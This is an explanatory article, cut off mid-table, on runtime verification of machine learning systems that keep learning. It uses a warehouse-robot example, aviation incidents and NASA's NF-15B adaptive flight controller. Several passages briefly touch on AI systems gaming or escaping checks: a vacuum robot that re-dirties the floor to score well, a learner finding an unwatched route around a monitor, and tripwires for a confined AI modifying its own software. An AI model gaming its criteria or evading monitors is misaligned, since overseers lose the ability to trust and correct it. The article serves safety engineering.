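# Runtime verification of machine learning systems that keep learning: why it needs explicit criteria

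## What is runtime verification, and why use it on a system that keeps learning?

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it runs. A program called the monitor compares what the system does with a criterion, an explicit statement that any given run of the system either meets or breaks. When the system breaks the criterion, the monitor raises an alarm or hands control to something safer. The method belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that reasons about programs mathematically. Its researchers have met under this name since a first workshop in 2001, but Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues point out in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that other engineering communities had been doing much the same thing for far longer under different names.

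Machine learning gives the method a new use. Most software stays the same between releases, but some learning systems keep adjusting themselves in service, and after a while the checks that engineers ran beforehand no longer describe the system that is running. A monitor checks behaviour, so it can keep working however much the system changes inside. However, someone has to write down the criterion it checks against, which is often the hard part for neural networks. These are programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights, adjusted by training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote.

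### From criterion to response

For example, a robot might carry goods around a warehouse where people also work. A neural network controls the robot's speed and keeps learning, adjusting its weights after every trip based on a reward for quick deliveries. The site's safety engineer has written one rule, which is that the robot must not exceed 2 m/s when a person is within 3 m.

That rule is the criterion. In English it leaves gaps (3 m from the robot's edge, or from its centre?), and an ambiguous sentence doesn't settle which runs count as good. Practitioners therefore prefer a formal language, and a criterion in such a language goes by the name of a property. The most common choice is temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. With $d$ for the distance to the nearest person in metres and $v$ for the robot's speed in metres per second, the rule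 becomes

$$\Box\,(d \le 3 \rightarrow v \le 2)$$

The box means "at every step from now on" and the arrow means "if, then".

Instrumentation comes next. It consists of the sensors and code that extract $d$ and $v$ from the robot's activity and pass them to the monitor. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish the name of an observation from the thing it stands for. In the robot's case, $d$ is the distance that a laser scanner or camera reports, which can differ from the actual distance to the nearest person. If the scanner misses someone crouching behind a pallet, $d$ is wrong, and the monitor will keep approving the robot's speed.

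The recorded sequence of observations is the trace. Suppose the instruments take a reading ten times a second as the robot and a worker approach each other:

| Time (s) | Distance $d$ (m) | Speed $v$ (m/s) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 | not yet decided |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 2.7 | not yet decided |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 2.4 | not yet decided |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 | broken |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | broken |

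The last column is the verdict, the monitor's output. The robot has done nothing wrong in the first three readings, but the monitor can't report "met" because the robot may still break the rule before the run ends. This is typical of safety properties, which are criteria requiring that something bad never happens. At 0.3 seconds the verdict becomes "broken" and stays that way, even though the robot slows to 1.9 m/s a moment later.

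For a rule this simple, the monitor is one comparison in a loop. For longer formulas, tools usually generate the monitor's code from the property, which leaves less room for programming mistakes in one of the parts everyone has to trust. Engineers also choose how tightly to couple the monitor to the system. If the robot waits for the monitor at every step, the monitor catches a violation at once but slows the robot's control loop. Running the two side by side avoids the slowdown, but the verdict may come late, and at 2.2 m/s the robot travels another 22 cm for each tenth of a second of delay.

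A monitor's verdict has no effect unless another part of the system responds to it. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the monitor notifies a command module that isolates the cause and attempts a recovery. One well-known version, the Simplex architecture, pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe with a simpler fallback controller that engineers have certified in advance. A decision module switches between them.

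A robot travelling at 4 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 3 m to slow to 2 m/s, so to obey the rule it must start braking 6 m away from a person who is standing still. A fallback that starts only after the verdict "broken" can limit the damage but cannot prevent the violation. To prevent it, the monitor has to block or replace the learner's unsafe actions before they take effect. Such a monitor is called a shield.

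No step in this chain uses the network's weights, so the monitor would work unchanged if the warehouse replaced the network with a different one or with a human operator using a joystick. Without the rule, though, the same instruments would record distances and speeds but produce no verdict.

Some criteria do require access to the learner's internals. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, designed a monitor for the learning process itself. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial, error and reward, and their monitor checks whether such a learner has seen enough of its environment. To check this, the monitor has to query the learner's policy, the function that picks its actions. In their example, a fictional scheduler for police patrols, the monitor first reports the property as violated, then as satisfied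 once there is enough data. Whether a monitor needs access to the learner's internals therefore depends on the criterion, and a speed limit can be checked without it.

### How it differs from testing and proof

Before release, engineers test a system by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they wanted. Proof also happens before release, but it covers every run that a mathematical model of the system allows. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, cites a standard example, seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification to rule out crashes and unsafe operations.

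Runtime verification lacks that breadth because it examines only the run in progress, but it needs no model of the system and no guesses about which inputs will occur. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues consider this its main advantage over testing, since the execution itself supplies the test cases. They see designing the criteria for judging those cases as the remaining difficulty.

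Testing and proof need some idea of correct behaviour too, but testing can use a much weaker one. To test a network that spots people in camera images, someone labels ten thousand pictures by hand and counts how often the network agrees. Nobody has to define what a person looks like in general, because each picture has its own label. Once the network is in use, pictures arrive without labels, so a monitor needs a rule that works on inputs no human has looked at. Much of the difficulty in monitoring neural networks comes from needing such a rule.

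### Which systems keep learning

Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, defines adaptive systems as "those that can change their behavior at runtime". The term "online learner" is narrower and means a system whose learned parameters keep changing while it is in service, as the warehouse robot's weights do.

People easily confuse online learners with three other designs. The first is a frozen model, which was trained in the past and whose parameters no longer change. Its behaviour may vary from day to day because its inputs vary, but it always applies the same weights to the same input. The second is a series of frozen models, as when the supplier collects data from the robots and ships new weights every quarter. The supplier can test each model before releasing it. The third is a table of preset responses. Engineers work out good settings in advance for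 a light load, a heavy load and a wet floor, and the robot looks up the row that applies. The robot can look adaptive because its behaviour changes at runtime, but nothing in it learns, and a tester can check the table row by row.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. According to *Static vs. Dynamic*, in the aviation newsletter flyingforaliving, aviation can certify static, learned AI now but may need years of research before it can certify AI that keeps learning.

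### Why evidence from before deployment loses force

Suppose the supplier puts the robot through 5,000 staged encounters with people and it keeps to the speed limit in every one. Call its weights during those tests $\theta_0$. In service, the learning algorithm $U$ takes the current weights and the latest experience $x_t$ and produces new weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, x_t)$$

After $t$ updates the robot is running on $\theta_t$. The 5,000 encounters were with $\theta_0$.

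By the equation, $\theta_t$ depends on the starting weights and the whole sequence of experiences $x_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}$. An engineer who had that sequence (and any random numbers the algorithm drew) could replay it and calculate exactly how the robot will respond to a given input, but nobody has the sequence before deployment. Tests can't cover all the possible sequences either. If each experience were one of only ten kinds, 100 updates would already allow $10^{100}$ different histories. Two robots that leave the factory identical will differ within weeks if one works nights in an empty aisle and the other works days among the packers. The night robot keeps collecting rewards for speed and hardly ever meets anyone, so the staged encounters are poor evidence of what it will do when it moves to the day shift.

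They still have some value. If the weights have changed only a little, behaviour in most situations has probably changed only a little too, but that claim needs its own evidence.

Several groups have identified this problem. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho note that safety, timeliness and robustness properties can all lapse in this way once a system learns during operation. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the US government, concluded that comprehensive testing in the traditional sense becomes impractical or impossible for systems whose response to a given input can change over time. The problem is acute in civil aviation because certification assumes that engineers have completely specified and verified correct behaviour before the aircraft flies, as a study by Rockwell Collins and SIFT describes. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety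 and Beneficence Research* (2017) describes a learner's future changes in response to new data as an underexplored challenge for verification. In 2022, Rueß and Burton observed that most testing methods for neural networks still assumed a fixed network, and they asked for ways to retest a changing one quickly, in real time if the application requires it.

Runtime verification avoids the problem by using a monitor and a fallback controller that do not learn. What engineers established about these two components in the laboratory still holds after a year of service, as long as the robot's hardware still works. Both components are also far smaller than the network. Engineers have to show that the monitor will detect trouble in time and that the fallback can handle it, but they no longer have to show that every possible $\theta_t$ is safe.

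### The condition, and two ways to read it

Runtime verification needs an explicit criterion because a verdict is the result of comparing a trace with one. The criterion doesn't have to be written in a specification language. Bartocci and colleagues mention monitors that look for deadlock (programs stuck waiting for one another) or memory errors without a property written in any such language. The programmer of a deadlock monitor still had to decide exactly what counts as a deadlock, and the code contains that criterion. Similarly, the criterion for an alarm on "unusual" behaviour consists of the measure of unusualness and the threshold that someone chose, whether or not it is a good criterion.

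The practical reading is that, for neural networks in particular, nobody knows how to write the criteria that often matter most. People can reasonably dispute this. The speed limit was easy to write because speed and distance are physical quantities that instruments can measure. "The camera network must recognise every person" matters at least as much for safety, but no one can state it as a condition on pixels. If someone could, the warehouse would hardly need the network. Criteria for conversation are even harder to write. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, offers the chatbot Tay as a cautionary tale. Tay quickly turned nasty once it was talking to people on a social network, and the remedy was to take it offline. People reading its messages could tell that something had gone wrong, but a monitor cannot evaluate "nasty" on a trace.

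Rueß and Burton argue that testing and symbolic verification have to change to cope with learned components, but that runtime verification does not. In their view, its main challenge is the ordinary engineering problem of running monitors efficiently without disturbing the system. Their typical requirement has the form "perform action a within n seconds of event e". They are right about requirements of this kind, which include the warehouse speed limit. However, they call their exposition sketchy and speculative in places, and they concede that many autonomous systems work in open environments, where no one can specify the desired behaviour for every set of conditions.

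Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues are more cautious. They write that defining failure may be fairly straightforward in conventional software, but that in deep learning systems (those that use neural networks with many layers) "one cannot generally characterize such violations precisely". They instead monitor surrogates, also called proxy criteria, which are measurable stand-ins such as whether an input looks unlike the training data.

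Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues sketch a design for a system that helps doctors diagnose heart disease, and it contains both situations. The system should raise an alert when it suggests a risky treatment, so a monitor looks up the treatment's side effects in a database. That is an explicit criterion, as checkable as the speed limit. The system's diagnoses should also be right about as often as a trained clinician's. No monitor can check that when the system makes a diagnosis, because nobody knows the correct one yet. The design instead checks the inputs for unfamiliar or invalid data and for leading questions from the user, but an answer can pass all of those checks and still be wrong. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues did not test the design as a whole, and in their survey of existing methods they found no suitable monitor for several requirements, including privacy in text and audio systems.

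Surrogates also weaken the argument for using a monitor on an online learner. A speed limit means the same thing whatever the weights are, but a measure of how far an input lies from the training data has to be updated as that data grows. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues therefore suggest recalibrating the monitors at set intervals if the system keeps learning. Part of the monitor then changes along with the system, and part of the evidence about the monitor goes out of date.

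The two camps disagree less than it first seems, because Rueß and Burton mean criteria about what a machine does in the world, while Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues mean criteria about whether a network's answers are correct. The warehouse robot needs both kinds, since its speed rule depends on detecting the person.

The Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* does not state the condition under either reading, and it does not mention runtime verification. The closest thing to a monitor in it is a list of possible "tripwires" for a confined AI system, such as unexpected use of memory or bandwidth, or the system modifying its own software beyond certain limits. These are runtime criteria, although the survey does not use that term.

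The survey also warns that criteria can be wrong even when someone has managed to write them. Software engineers commonly find that a correct specification is harder to write than correct code, and no one can prove a specification right, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. The survey's example, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do very well by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The warehouse rule has a similar flaw. A robot that drives into a worker at 1.9 m/s complies with the rule, so the monitor will raise no alarm.

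## What makes a criterion checkable while a system runs?

A monitor can use only the part of the run that has already happened. That is enough to check the warehouse rule, because a single reading can prove a violation. "Every order eventually reaches the packing station" is harder to check, because an order that has sat on the shelf for six hours doesn't violate it, since the robot may still fetch the order later.

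### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave this difference its standard mathematical form. They model a run as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$, in which a program that stops simply repeats its last state. A property is the set $P$ of all runs that satisfy it. With $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run, $P$ is a safety property if

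$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Every run that breaks the property therefore has an identifiable point after which no continuation $\beta$ can make the run satisfy it. In the warehouse, that point came at 0.3 seconds.

$P$ is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states $\alpha$ has some continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

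A liveness property can still be satisfied no matter what has happened in the run so far. Termination is a liveness property, and so is the guarantee that every request eventually gets an answer.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "The robot stays in its bay until a supervisor releases it" rules out leaving early, which is safety, and also requires that the supervisor eventually releases it, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A monitor can catch violations of the safety part even when it can't determine whether the run satisfies the whole property. This doesn't help with a pure liveness property, because every run satisfies its safety part.

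### Verdicts on an unfinished run

The three verdicts in the warehouse table follow a scheme from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. LTL is linear temporal logic, in which the warehouse formula is written. The verdict on a finite trace is "met" if every possible continuation satisfies the property, "broken" if none does, and "not yet decided" otherwise. In one of their examples, a program must not start parallel threads until it has finished initialising. If a thread starts first, the verdict is "broken". If initialisation finishes first, the verdict is "met", and the monitor can stop because nothing later can change that verdict.

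For some properties, the verdict is always "not yet decided". One example is "$p$ happens infinitely often", written $\Box\Diamond p$, where the diamond means "eventually". Suppose $p$ is a robot's visit to the charging station. However often the robot has visited so far, it may keep visiting forever or never visit again, so every finite trace has one continuation that satisfies the property and another that violates it. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no further observations could lead to a final verdict, and they call a property monitorable if it has no ugly traces. For $\Box\Diamond p$ every finite trace is ugly, including the empty one, so the property is not monitorable.

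Such properties are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues ran their monitor generator on 97 formulas from a collection of specifications for real systems. For 43 of them (44 in another passage of the paper), it produced a monitor with a single state, whose output never changes. Most of the other monitors were small, although in the worst case a monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

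Bauer and colleagues use a counterexample to show that, contrary to popular belief, safety properties are not the only monitorable ones. Adapted to the warehouse, their property requires that the robot either completes its order, and is idle or moving at every step until then, or stays idle for ever. The monitor can report the property as met when the robot completes its order, or as broken if the robot breaks down before then and is neither idle nor moving. Since one or the other can always still happen, the property is monitorable. A robot that wanders the aisles for ever also violates the property, but no single moment proves the violation. The monitor's output is then the same as for a robot that stays idle for ever, which is allowed. If a monitor never reports a violation of a safety property, there was no violation, but this inference does not hold for monitorable properties in general.

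*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor that gets more information from the same traces by grading its verdict. For "always $p$", it separately tracks whether $p$ holds at every step, at every step from some point on, infinitely often, and at least once. The paper's example is a drone that must stay stable throughout its mission but has a shaky take-off in bad weather. An ordinary monitor reports a violation for the rest of the flight, while this one reports a partial violation and then, once the drone steadies, a partial satisfaction as well.

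Under this scheme, every formula in the collection that Bauer and colleagues used becomes monitorable, but the gain is smaller than it sounds. For "infinitely often $p$", the first occurrence of $p$ settles the weakest of the four questions, and the other three can never be settled. The warehouse manager learns that the robot has found its charger once, but not whether it will keep finding it.

### What a monitor can prevent

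Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which policies a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a policy. The mechanism observes only one run, so the policy has to classify each run on its own. It can't observe later steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so it must reject an unacceptable partial run even if a later step would have corrected it. It must also reject every bad run after a finite time. Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so halting can enforce only safety properties.

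Some safety properties can't be enforced by halting the program either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property because a violation can be established from a finite trace. But time keeps passing after the program halts, so the user is still waiting. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, halting works, because a halted program takes no more steps.

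Physical machines have this problem because of momentum as well as time. The warehouse robot does not stop immediately when its motors lose power, and an aircraft is still flying after its controller halts. The response therefore has to be an action, such as braking or switching to the fallback.

A monitor more powerful than Schneider's, one that can suppress a program's actions or insert its own, can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. For instance, it can hold back the steps of a transaction until the whole transaction is acceptable. Designers can also enforce a stricter policy than they need, since ruling out extra runs never breaks a safety property. Schneider notes that the strictest policy allows no runs at all. Such a policy would keep a robot within its speed limit only by preventing it from moving.

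### How a deadline makes liveness checkable

*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes a failure on an Airbus A340-642 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. On this type of aircraft, two computers manage how fuel is pumped between tanks, and the one that appears healthier is in control. The computer in control was working out the right commands for the pumps, but one of its faults kept it from putting them on the data bus, so the pumps never received them. The backup systems stayed off because the computers did not indicate that both had failed.

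FlightGlobal reported that the automatic feed from the centre tank stopped three hours into the flight. The crew got no warning. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2007) puts the loss of the first engine about 11 hours after take-off. A second engine began to lose power a few minutes later and recovered when the pilots opened the crossfeed valves, though Rushby writes that both engines flamed out. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Air Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) lists the failed outputs of the controlling computer as the first cause.

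The requirement that failed was a liveness property, that fuel eventually gets pumped, and this seems to put the incident out of a monitor's reach. Rushby's solution is to add a deadline. "The fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour" is a safety property, because an hour without pumping proves a violation. In symbols the change is small:

$$\Box\Diamond\,\text{pump} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \Box\Diamond^{[0,60]}\,\text{pump}$$

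The formula on the left means "infinitely often", and no finite trace can show whether it holds. The formula on the right has an interval in minutes, so checking it from any given moment takes at most an hour of observation.

If the pumps last ran when the automatic feed stopped, this rule would have raised an alarm about four hours into the flight and seven hours before the first engine failed. But the monitor would have had to read the pumps themselves or the fuel levels. The computer's commands were correct, so a monitor that read only those would have found nothing wrong.

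Someone also has to justify the one-hour limit. A gap of 61 minutes may be harmless when the tanks feeding the engines are full, and 59 minutes may be too long when they are nearly empty. Rushby suggests also monitoring the minimum levels in those tanks, which is closer to what the pilots care about. Since halting the fuel computer would not move any fuel, the useful response to a missed deadline is to switch computers or tell the crew.

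### Measuring the margin

A verdict of "met" or "broken" leaves out how far the system was from the limit, so a robot that passes a worker at 1.99 m/s gets the same verdict as one that passes at 0.5 m/s. Signal temporal logic is a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, such as speeds and voltages. Bartocci and colleagues describe its basic statements as having the form $f(x_1[t], \ldots, x_n[t]) > 0$, meaning that some function of the signals is positive at time $t$. The logic has no "next step" operator because continuous time has no next step.

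The value of $f$ determines whether the statement is true, and researchers have also used it to define a robustness score for whole formulas. The sign of the score gives the verdict. Mascle and colleagues explain that its size indicates how far the values could shift without changing that verdict.

For the warehouse rule the score is easy to build. "If $d \le 3$ then $v \le 2$" is equivalent to "$d > 3$ or $v \le 2$". The margins of the two parts are $d - 3$ and $2 - v$. An "or" takes the larger margin, because one true part is enough, so the score at each step is

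$$\max(d - 3,\; 2 - v)$$

"Always" then takes the smallest score over all the steps, because one bad step is enough to break the rule.

| Distance $d$ (m) | Speed $v$ (m/s) | $d - 3$ | $2 - v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.8 | 2.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The robot is fast but far away in the first row, and close but slow in the second. It breaks the rule in the third row, and a run containing all three readings scores −0.2.

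The score can also warn of a violation before it happens. In the earlier encounter between the robot and a worker, the readings at 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds all had the verdict "not yet decided", but their scores fell from 1.1 to 0.7 to 0.3. An alarm set to go off below 0.5 would have done so one reading before the violation.

The size of the score depends on the units of measurement, although its sign does not. In the third row, the robot was 0.2 m too close and 0.4 m/s too fast, and the formula compares those two numbers directly even though they measure different things. If the instruments report distance in centimetres, the margins become −20 and −0.4, and the score changes from −0.2 to −0.4. The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a typical value first. With 3 m and 2 m/s as the typical values, the third row scores about −0.07. Choosing these values means deciding how much distance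 is worth how much speed, so the engineer should choose them deliberately, especially if the alarm depends on them.

### Where criteria come from

Rushby advises against basing a monitor on the detailed requirements for individual software components. Developers of critical software already test their code against those requirements so thoroughly that the finished code seldom violates them, and a component can meet all of its own requirements while the whole system is in trouble. In the A340, the requirements themselves were at fault, so checking the fuel computers against them would not have revealed the problem.

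He recommends starting from the assurance case, which is the explicit argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, along with the evidence for it. Rushby would write its steps as theorems of the form

$$A_1, \ldots, A_n, S \vdash R$$

This means that the requirement $R$ follows from the system design $S$ together with the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$. Before the warehouse robot learns anything, $R$ is the speed rule and $S$ is the robot with its original weights. $A_1$ might be that the scanner detects everyone within 8 m, and $A_2$ might be that the floor is dry enough to brake at 2 m/s².

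A monitor can then check both the requirement and the assumptions. A broken assumption is a weaker signal than a broken requirement. For example, a wet floor harms no one if nobody is walking in that aisle. Rushby accepts that it is sometimes enough to log the broken assumption and wait for something more definite.

Not every assumption can be observed. The robot can check the floor by comparing the braking it commands with the braking it gets. It can't check $A_1$ in the same way, because a person the scanner misses doesn't appear in the scanner's data.

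Rushby's example is a Boeing 777 that left Perth on 1 August 2005. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007) reports that as the plane climbed through about 38,000 feet, the crew saw a low-airspeed warning while the indicator for sideways slip swung fully to the right. According to Rushby, the unit that supplies the autopilot with air and motion data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but the restart procedure assumed that at most one would be faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs. "At most one accelerometer is faulty" is a precise criterion, but a monitor would need to know which accelerometers are faulty to check it, and Rushby observes that fault tolerance would be easy if engineers could always find that out.

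Johnson and Holloway, of the University of Glasgow and NASA, quote the investigation's finding that the software accepted inputs from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. A monitor with access to the fault record could have enforced the narrower rule "never use a sensor marked as faulty", though this rule would not cover faults that nobody had recorded.

If the system learns, the theorem goes out of date just as test results do. The proof is still valid, but the premise $S$ no longer describes the robot. The remedy is to leave the learner out of the premises:

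$$A_1, \ldots, A_n, M, F \vdash R$$

Here $M$ is the monitor and $F$ is the fallback, neither of which learns. This design usually needs an extra assumption, for example that the learner can't raise the robot's speed so quickly that $M$ reacts too late. That assumption has to hold for any weights the learner might have, so it should be based on something like the power of the motors.

In a talk the same year, *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, Rushby (2008) argued that part of the assurance case can move into service because adaptive systems have already moved part of the design there. His modest version monitors the assumptions and triggers a recovery when one fails. In his ambitious version, software constructs the controller at runtime, with a guarantee of safe behaviour. He expected this to be harder for adaptive control.

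### Criteria that compare several runs

Suppose a bank uses an online learner to decide on loans, and the criterion is that an applicant's sex makes no difference to the decision. If the system turns down a woman, a monitor would have to compare that decision with the one the system would have made about a man with the same application, but the trace contains no such man. Fairness in this sense is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs rather than of any single run.

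Schneider's theory excludes hyperproperties from the start because the mechanism classifies each run separately. His example is information flow. Whether a secret has leaked into a program's output in one run depends partly on what the output would have been in other runs with a different secret. His workaround is a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run. For example, forbidding the program to send any message after it has read a file prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless messages.

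The bank could similarly forbid its system to read the field for sex. A monitor can check that, but first names carry much of the same information. A better option is to run a second copy of the model on the same application with the sex changed and have the monitor compare the two runs. The copy must have the same weights, so for an online learner the comparison has to happen before the next update. Someone must also decide which other fields to change, because an unchanged first name can still indicate the original sex. Other fairness monitors compare approval rates over many decisions, which gives a statistical estimate but doesn't show whether the woman's own application was treated fairly. If the weights change between those decisions, the rates combine results from different versions of the system.

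### Five tests for a criterion

Someone who proposes a criterion for a system that keeps learning can put five questions to it before building anything.

1. Can the monitor observe it? A sensor for the right quantity is only part of the answer. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. Missing one route leaves a gap that produces no alarm. This matters more with a learner, which may find the unwatched route by trial and error if it pays better.

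2. Can a finite trace decide it? The proposer should be able to describe a recording that would prove a violation. If every candidate leaves room for "it might still happen later", the criterion needs a deadline. If only some violations would show up in a recording, a quiet monitor is weak evidence that all is well.

3. Does the verdict come early enough to act on? The warehouse rule fails this test as it stands. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs $(v^2 - 4)/4$ metres to slow from $v$ to 2 m/s. In the earlier encounter, the reading at 0.1 seconds was 3.7 m and 2.7 m/s, so the robot needed 0.82 m and had only 0.7 m left before the 3 m line. The violation was already unavoidable, although the verdict was "not yet decided" and the robustness score was a comfortable-looking 0.7. A shield should enforce $d - 3 \ge (v^2 - 4)/4$ whenever $v$ is above 2, with a further allowance for people who are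 walking towards the robot.

4. Is it tied to the harm? On 12 May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a major upset. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Rushby recounts that the display system had a built-in check that treated such a rate as implausible, and it responded with a reset that blanked the pilots' instruments. The check was observable, quick and decidable from a single reading. But it tested whether the data looked normal, which is a different matter from whether the aircraft was in danger, and the reset made the danger worse.

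5. Does it stay valid after the system learns? The warehouse speed limit does, and the engineers of NASA's NF-15B, a research aircraft with a neural network that learned in flight, needed limits of this kind. A criterion based on past behaviour is more fragile. Rushby describes monitors that record how software behaves during testing and raise an alarm when it later departs from that record. This is reasonable for software that never changes, but an online learner departs from the record whenever it learns something, including when it improves.

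Sometimes a criterion has to change while the system runs. Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, studied a network of body sensors that tracks a patient's vital signs, where a worsening condition may call for more sensors and new rules. Restarting the monitor with an updated rule would erase its record of which sensors had already reported, and could leave the patient unassisted for a while. Their method edits the monitor while it runs and keeps that record, and it was more than five times faster than redeploying and restarting. A human still decides whether and how to change a criterion. There is a strong reason to keep that arrangement for an online learner, because limits that the system could relax whenever they got in the way would not constrain it.

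## How did written limits work for a neural network that learned in flight?

In 2006, test pilots at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California flew the NF-15B, a heavily modified early F-15 fighter, with a neural network that kept adjusting its weights in flight. The project, called the Intelligent Flight Control System, aimed to keep damaged aircraft flyable. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues observe in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that pilots who landed severely damaged aircraft safely have usually been both very skilled and very lucky. The engineers hoped that a learning controller would reduce the need for skill and luck.

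They used software to simulate two failures. In one, they froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch (nose up or down) and roll. A pull on the stick then produced half the usual pitching and a strong unwanted roll. In the other, they made the aircraft less stable by altering the signal to the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings. The network received no information about which failure had occurred and had to work from errors in the aircraft's response.

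### How the controller learned

When the pilot moves the stick, a reference model calculates how a well-behaved aircraft would rotate. The controller then runs simplified equations of motion in reverse to find the control-surface positions that should produce that rotation, a technique called dynamic inversion. The equations are only approximate, and a jammed surface makes them worse, so the actual rotation differs from the reference by some error $x_e$. A conventional feedback term corrects for it:

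$$U_{dd} = K_i \int x_e\,dt + K_p x_e + K_d \dot{x}_e$$

The gains $K$ stay fixed, so this term copes with ordinary errors but less well with a large change in the aircraft. The network adds a correction of its own:

$$U_{ad} = W^T B_a$$

$B_a$ is a list of inputs, such as the processed pilot commands and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), and $W$ holds the weights. The network is therefore just a weighted sum of its inputs, with seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. It was an online learner because a rule changed those weights 80 times a second. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe the rule, which in its usual form is

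$$\dot{W} = -G\,(Z B_a + L\,|Z|\,W)$$

Here $\dot{W}$ is the rate at which the weights change, $Z$ is a learning signal computed from the error, and $G$ sets the speed of learning. The first term moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The second pulls them back towards zero, and $L$ sets how strongly. If a frozen stabilator keeps the nose short of the position the reference model specifies, the error persists, and the weights keep changing until the network supplies the missing command.

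The engineers didn't want the network to react to every small error, so they gave each input a dead zone, a range of errors that the learning rule ignores. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with a healthy aircraft. They then set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw, a choice that later caused trouble.

### What the proof covered

The design came with a mathematical proof, using Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, that the weights and the tracking error stay bounded. The method involves finding a quantity that behaves like energy, growing as the errors and weights move away from their ideal values, and showing that it always decreases once it exceeds some level. Rysdyk and Calise (2005), in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities*, used such an analysis to derive update laws for this kind of controller.

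Part of the argument can be read off the learning rule. Take half the squared length of the weight vector as the energy, and let $G$ be a single positive number. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|^2 \;\le\; -G\,|Z|\,\|W\|\,\bigl(L\|W\| - \|B_a\|\bigr)$$

Once $\|W\|$ exceeds $\|B_a\|/L$, the bracket is positive and the weights can't grow further. The inputs $B_a$ include the aircraft's motion, so a full proof has to bound the tracking error at the same time.

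A bound of this kind may not be safe. Halving $L$ doubles it, and the inequality does not account for how much force the airframe can take. The proof also does not cover hardware failures, and the network ran on one research computer with no backup. The team had accepted that risk to keep the hardware and software simple. The worst case they worried about was a "hardover", in which a faulty command rapidly drives a control surface to an extreme position and holds it there. A broken processor could cause a hardover even if the learning rule were perfect.

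Real hardware also introduced a lag between the network and the flight computer. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that it was four to five cycles, or about 50 to 60 milliseconds. The lag produced errors that the network could not remove, so one of its weights kept growing. A larger weight made the controller react more strongly, which could cause oscillations and therefore more error. The team limited this growth with fixed caps on the weights and large dead zones.

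The aircraft therefore needed monitors. It could already fall back on its conventional control laws, which ran on four redundant channels, so the arrangement was a version of the Simplex architecture. The pilots also required that switching the network off not jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from steady flight, where 1 g is the ordinary force of gravity.

### A correct limit that came too late

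The first monitor was a table of flight limits called Pick-a-Limit. If any quantity left its range, the flight computer dropped the network and returned to the conventional control laws. Pilots could choose a narrow or a wide version of the table. These are some of its entries:

| Quantity | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
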